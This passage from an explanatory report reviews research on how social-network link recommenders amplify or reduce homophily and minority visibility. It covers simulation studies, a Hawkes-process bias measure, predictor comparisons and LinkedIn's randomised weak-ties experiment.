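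In both versions, the number of people with k links falls roughly as k^−β, so a group with a higher β has proportionally fewer very popular members. The main theorem in *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks* (Stoica, 2023) is that β is above 3 for the minority and below 3 for the majority, and that recommendations widen the gap. If the values were 3.2 and 2.8, the ratio of minority to majority members would fall by a factor of about 2.5 with each tenfold increase in the number of links. If recommendations moved the values to 3.3 and 2.7, the ratio would fall by a factor of about 4.

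The theorem assumes that both groups are equally homophilic. Stoica's slides show that when they are not, the advantage can reverse, so that recommendations amplify the minority's lead.

### When does a minority gain?

The majority's preferences matter most in *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*. Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021) generated networks of 2,000 people with one-way links, like follows on Twitter. The chance that person i links to person j was proportional to

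h × (number of links j already receives)

where h reflects how much i's group favours j's group. For links within a group, 0.5 means no preference and higher values mean homophily. They then ranked everyone with PageRank, which scores people by how often a random walker following links would reach them, and with Who-to-Follow, a method from Twitter.

The minority had less than its fair share of the top places when the majority was homophilic, about its fair share when the majority was neutral, and more than its fair share when the majority preferred the minority. A minority that was under-represented in the top 5% usually remained so until the list covered about the top 80%.

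Espín-Noboa and colleagues suggest that minority members could gain visibility by creating more links or by becoming more homophilic than the majority. Both strategies leave the work to the disadvantaged group, and the second would increase segregation. The researchers acknowledge that these strategies may not work everywhere.

These rankings describe a single moment, and *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities* (Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues, 2020) also studied a single round of suggestions. Its follow-up, *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (Fabbri, Croci and colleagues, 2021), simulated 20 rounds. It started from 500,000 users of Tuenti, divided by age at 16, then relabelled people and redirected links to vary the minority's size and homophily. In each round, a random 20% of users each saw three friends of friends as suggestions and accepted one on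 average.

A homophilic minority received more than its share of suggestions, and its advantage grew over time. A minority that mostly linked to the majority received less than its share. Both effects were strongest with matrix factorisation and a random-walk method, and much weaker with Adamic/Adar.

In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) ran 30 rounds of recommendations on artificial networks of 1,000 people, built with the same formula as Espín-Noboa's. Each round, everyone accepted their top suggestion and dropped a random link. The researchers measured visibility as the minority's share of the top 10% by PageRank. Unlike in Fabbri's results, a minority could lose visibility even when both groups were homophilic.

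The studies disagree mostly because they define "equally homophilic" differently. The table compares the minority's share of people, of existing links, and of suggestions made by following two links at random. The last two shares are calculated from the studies' settings, assuming that everyone creates the same number of links.

| Network | Share of people | Share of links received | Share of two-step suggestions | Simulated result for the minority |
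|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups have h = 0.8 | 30% | 17% | 11% | Lost visibility with three of five recommenders |
| Both groups have h = 0.2 | 30% | 83% | 62% | Lost visibility |
| Both groups send 90% of links to their own members | 30% | 34% | 37% | Gained suggestions |
| Minority sends 50% of links to its own members, majority is neutral | 10% | 14% | 16% | Gained suggestions |
| Minority sends 5% of links to its own members, majority is neutral | 30% | 23% | 24% | Lost suggestions slightly |

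In the first row, the two groups have equally strong preferences for their own members. But people also favour those who are already popular, and most popular people belong to the majority, so minority members send only 44% of their links to each other. In the third row, the groups have equal shares of same-group links. For a minority with only 30% of the population to send 90% of its links to its own members, it must have a much stronger preference than the majority, and it receives more than its share of links from the start. Recommendations then increase the lead of whichever group is already ahead.

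The second row is an exception because the minority starts far ahead and recommendations reduce its lead. When nearly everyone links to the other group, a friend of a friend tends to be in one's own group. Majority members send 95% of their links to the minority, but only 57% of their friend-of-a-friend suggestions are minority members. Links within the minority increase even as its lead shrinks, which Ferrara and colleagues found surprising.

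In the last row, the simple calculation predicts a slight gain, but Fabbri and colleagues found a small loss.

It is also unclear how the minority's size and homophily each affect the change. Fabbri and colleagues conclude that homophily affects how fast it happens and size affects how large it is, but their description of the detailed results suggests the opposite.

### Who benefits within each group

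A group's gain can go mostly to its most popular members. In Fabbri's network with a homophilic minority of 10%, the top 1% of the minority received more than 75% of the minority's suggestions after five rounds. The majority's suggestions were also concentrated, and most recommenders increased this concentration.

Ferrara and colleagues found that node2vec made the number of incoming links more equal over time, while the other four recommenders made it less equal. Its effects on the minority's visibility were also smaller and more balanced than theirs. But when both groups were homophilic, node2vec kept increasing the share of same-group links, which deepened segregation.

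In Fabbri's simulations, it made little difference whether users took the first suggestion, picked one at random or favoured higher-ranked ones. None of these rules took account of users' groups, so the simulations didn't test the behaviour most relevant to homophily, a preference for accepting people from one's own group. If users have that preference, it and the suggestions reinforce each other, as in Asikainen's model of friends of friends.

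### Separating baseline tendencies from reinforcement

An increase in same-group links could come from people's own tendencies or from recommendations. Perez, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution*, try to separate the two with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. For each group pair, the current rate of interactions is

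μ + the sum of α × e^(−β × time since the event), over all past events

Here μ is the baseline rate, α is the strength of reinforcement and β is how quickly its effect fades. α can differ for every combination of group pairs, so an interaction between two men can make others between men more likely without affecting those between women. Perez and colleagues treat the baseline as choice homophily and the reinforcement as induced homophily. That is a simplification, because a baseline measured before any recommendations could also reflect whom people had the chance to meet.

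They then compare two measures of bias:

- **Empirical bias** is the same-group share of all interactions so far.
- **Instantaneous bias** is the same-group share of the current rates.

Suppose 60% of a network's first 1,000 interactions are same-group, and a new recommender then raises the share among new interactions to 80%. After another 100 interactions, the share across all interactions (empirical bias) has risen only to 62%, while the share among new ones (instantaneous bias) is 80%. A platform would notice the change much sooner by tracking instantaneous bias.

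In the simplest case, where each group pair reinforces only itself, the long-run rate is μ / (1 − α/β). Each interaction directly triggers α/β others on average, and these trigger more. If α/β is 0.6, each spontaneous interaction leads to an average of 2.5 interactions, including itself. If α/β reaches 1, activity grows without limit.

When several group pairs affect each other, the spectral radius of the matrix of reinforcement strengths, divided by β, takes the place of α/β. Perez and colleagues prove that average rates converge exponentially whenever this number is below 1. Convergence is slower the closer the number is to 1. With β = 1, the rates' remaining distance to their limits halves in about 1.7 units of time when the number is 0.6, and in about 14 units when it is 0.95.

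A network can be stable and still highly segregated, so settling doesn't mean that bias has fallen. A correction that encourages cross-group interactions can also increase total reinforcement and slow the approach to a stable state, so a short test might miss the correction's full effect.

The paper illustrates the model with a professional network of men and women. The long-run rates below follow from its baseline rates and reinforcement strengths.

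| Group pair | Baseline rate (share) | Long-run rate (share) |
|---|---|---|
| Man–man | 0.80 (53%) | 2.11 (61%) |
| Woman–woman | 0.50 (33%) | 0.91 (26%) |
| Woman–man | 0.20 (13%) | 0.44 (13%) |

The same-group share rises only from 86.7% to 87.3%, although the share of interactions between men rises by 8 points and the share between women falls by 7. Instantaneous bias therefore has the same weakness as the two-way parity gap, because it adds the groups together.

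### Which predictors amplified homophily?

Perez and colleagues also ran six predictors in simulated networks of 300 people in three groups. In one version they trained each predictor once, and in the other they retrained it midway through. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Predictor | Instantaneous bias, trained once | Instantaneous bias, retrained | Parity gap, trained once | Parity gap, retrained |
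|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| CrossWalk | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| UGE | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| DeBayes | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| node2vec | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| FairDrop | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Retraining made the ordinary graph neural network more segregating, as it did with the crude predictor in the 100-person example. Perez and colleagues conclude that regular updates amplify homophily unless the predictor has a fairness constraint, but their results are less clear-cut. Node2vec, which has no such constraint, did about as well as DeBayes and FairDrop, and its small increase after retraining was no larger than the variation between runs. CrossWalk was designed for fairness but did as badly as the uncorrected neural network.

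The CrossWalk result is uncertain, however. The paper's appendix describes CrossWalk as reinforcing groups only weakly and UGE as reinforcing them strongly. This conflicts with the order in the table. The researchers also used default settings for every method, and a correction's effect can depend heavily on its settings.

FairDrop and DeBayes appear to have prevented further amplification without undoing the existing homophily. If the three groups were equal in size, about a third of random interactions would be same-group, compared with the 61% to 65% that the best predictors produced. FairDrop also slightly increased reinforcement between different group pairs, and Perez and colleagues warn that cross-group interactions could eventually grow out of control.

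### Evidence from live platforms

All the results so far in this section come from calculations, simulations or recommenders whose suggestions no user saw. Records from a live platform show what people did, but not what they would have done without suggestions. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023) gives this as one reason researchers use simulation. Another is that platforms generally keep their algorithms and data private, as Ferrara and colleagues point out.

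Perez and colleagues applied their measure to German political retweets from 2021, a network of 70,384 Twitter accounts. Instantaneous bias was high throughout and peaked in July, well before the September election. They don't claim to know the cause. The high level results partly from their method, which assigned political sides to clusters of accounts that retweeted each other.

Ferrara and colleagues cite an analysis of Twitter in which the most popular users gained substantially more than average from the platform's follow suggestions. A gender or region with more of the popular accounts would probably gain too, though not necessarily, because suggestions may not favour popular people equally in every group.

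The strongest causal evidence comes from LinkedIn. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) analysed randomised experiments on the site's connection suggestions, which covered more than 20 million people over five years. During that time, members formed 2 billion new ties and 600,000 new jobs were created. According to Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*, LinkedIn randomly varied how many strong and weak ties it suggested. A tie was weaker if the two people shared a smaller proportion of their connections.

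MIT News reports that weak ties were more useful for finding jobs, especially in more digital industries. The relationship was nonlinear, so suggesting ever weaker ties would not keep helping by the same amount. Because LinkedIn assigned the suggestions at random, the difference in jobs can't be explained only by the kind of person who seeks out distant contacts.

Predictors that rank people by shared friends favour strong ties, which are easier to predict but may be less useful for finding work. Evaluating a system only by how many suggestions people accept could miss this drawback.

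The experiment doesn't show that cross-gender or cross-region ties lead to more jobs. Two women in the same city can have a weak tie, while a woman and a man who share many colleagues have a strong tie. In the 100-person example, B–B pairs have fewer common neighbours than A–B pairs, so many of the weakest possible ties are within group B.

None of these live studies measured how years of suggestions changed the gender or regional mix of people's connections. LinkedIn's gender test of suggested profiles, described earlier, measured clicks and responses to connection requests, not segregation. The large difference between Facebook's 2011 and 2025 gender figures doesn't show whether suggestions changed the mix either, because neither study had a comparison group without suggestions.

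A platform could test this by randomly varying the share of cross-gender or cross-region suggestions, as LinkedIn did with weak ties. One person's new links would complicate the comparison, because they also change which friends of friends the system suggests to the people around them. Assigning whole communities to different versions would reduce this problem, but the platform would have few cross-region candidates to suggest in communities that are mostly from one region.
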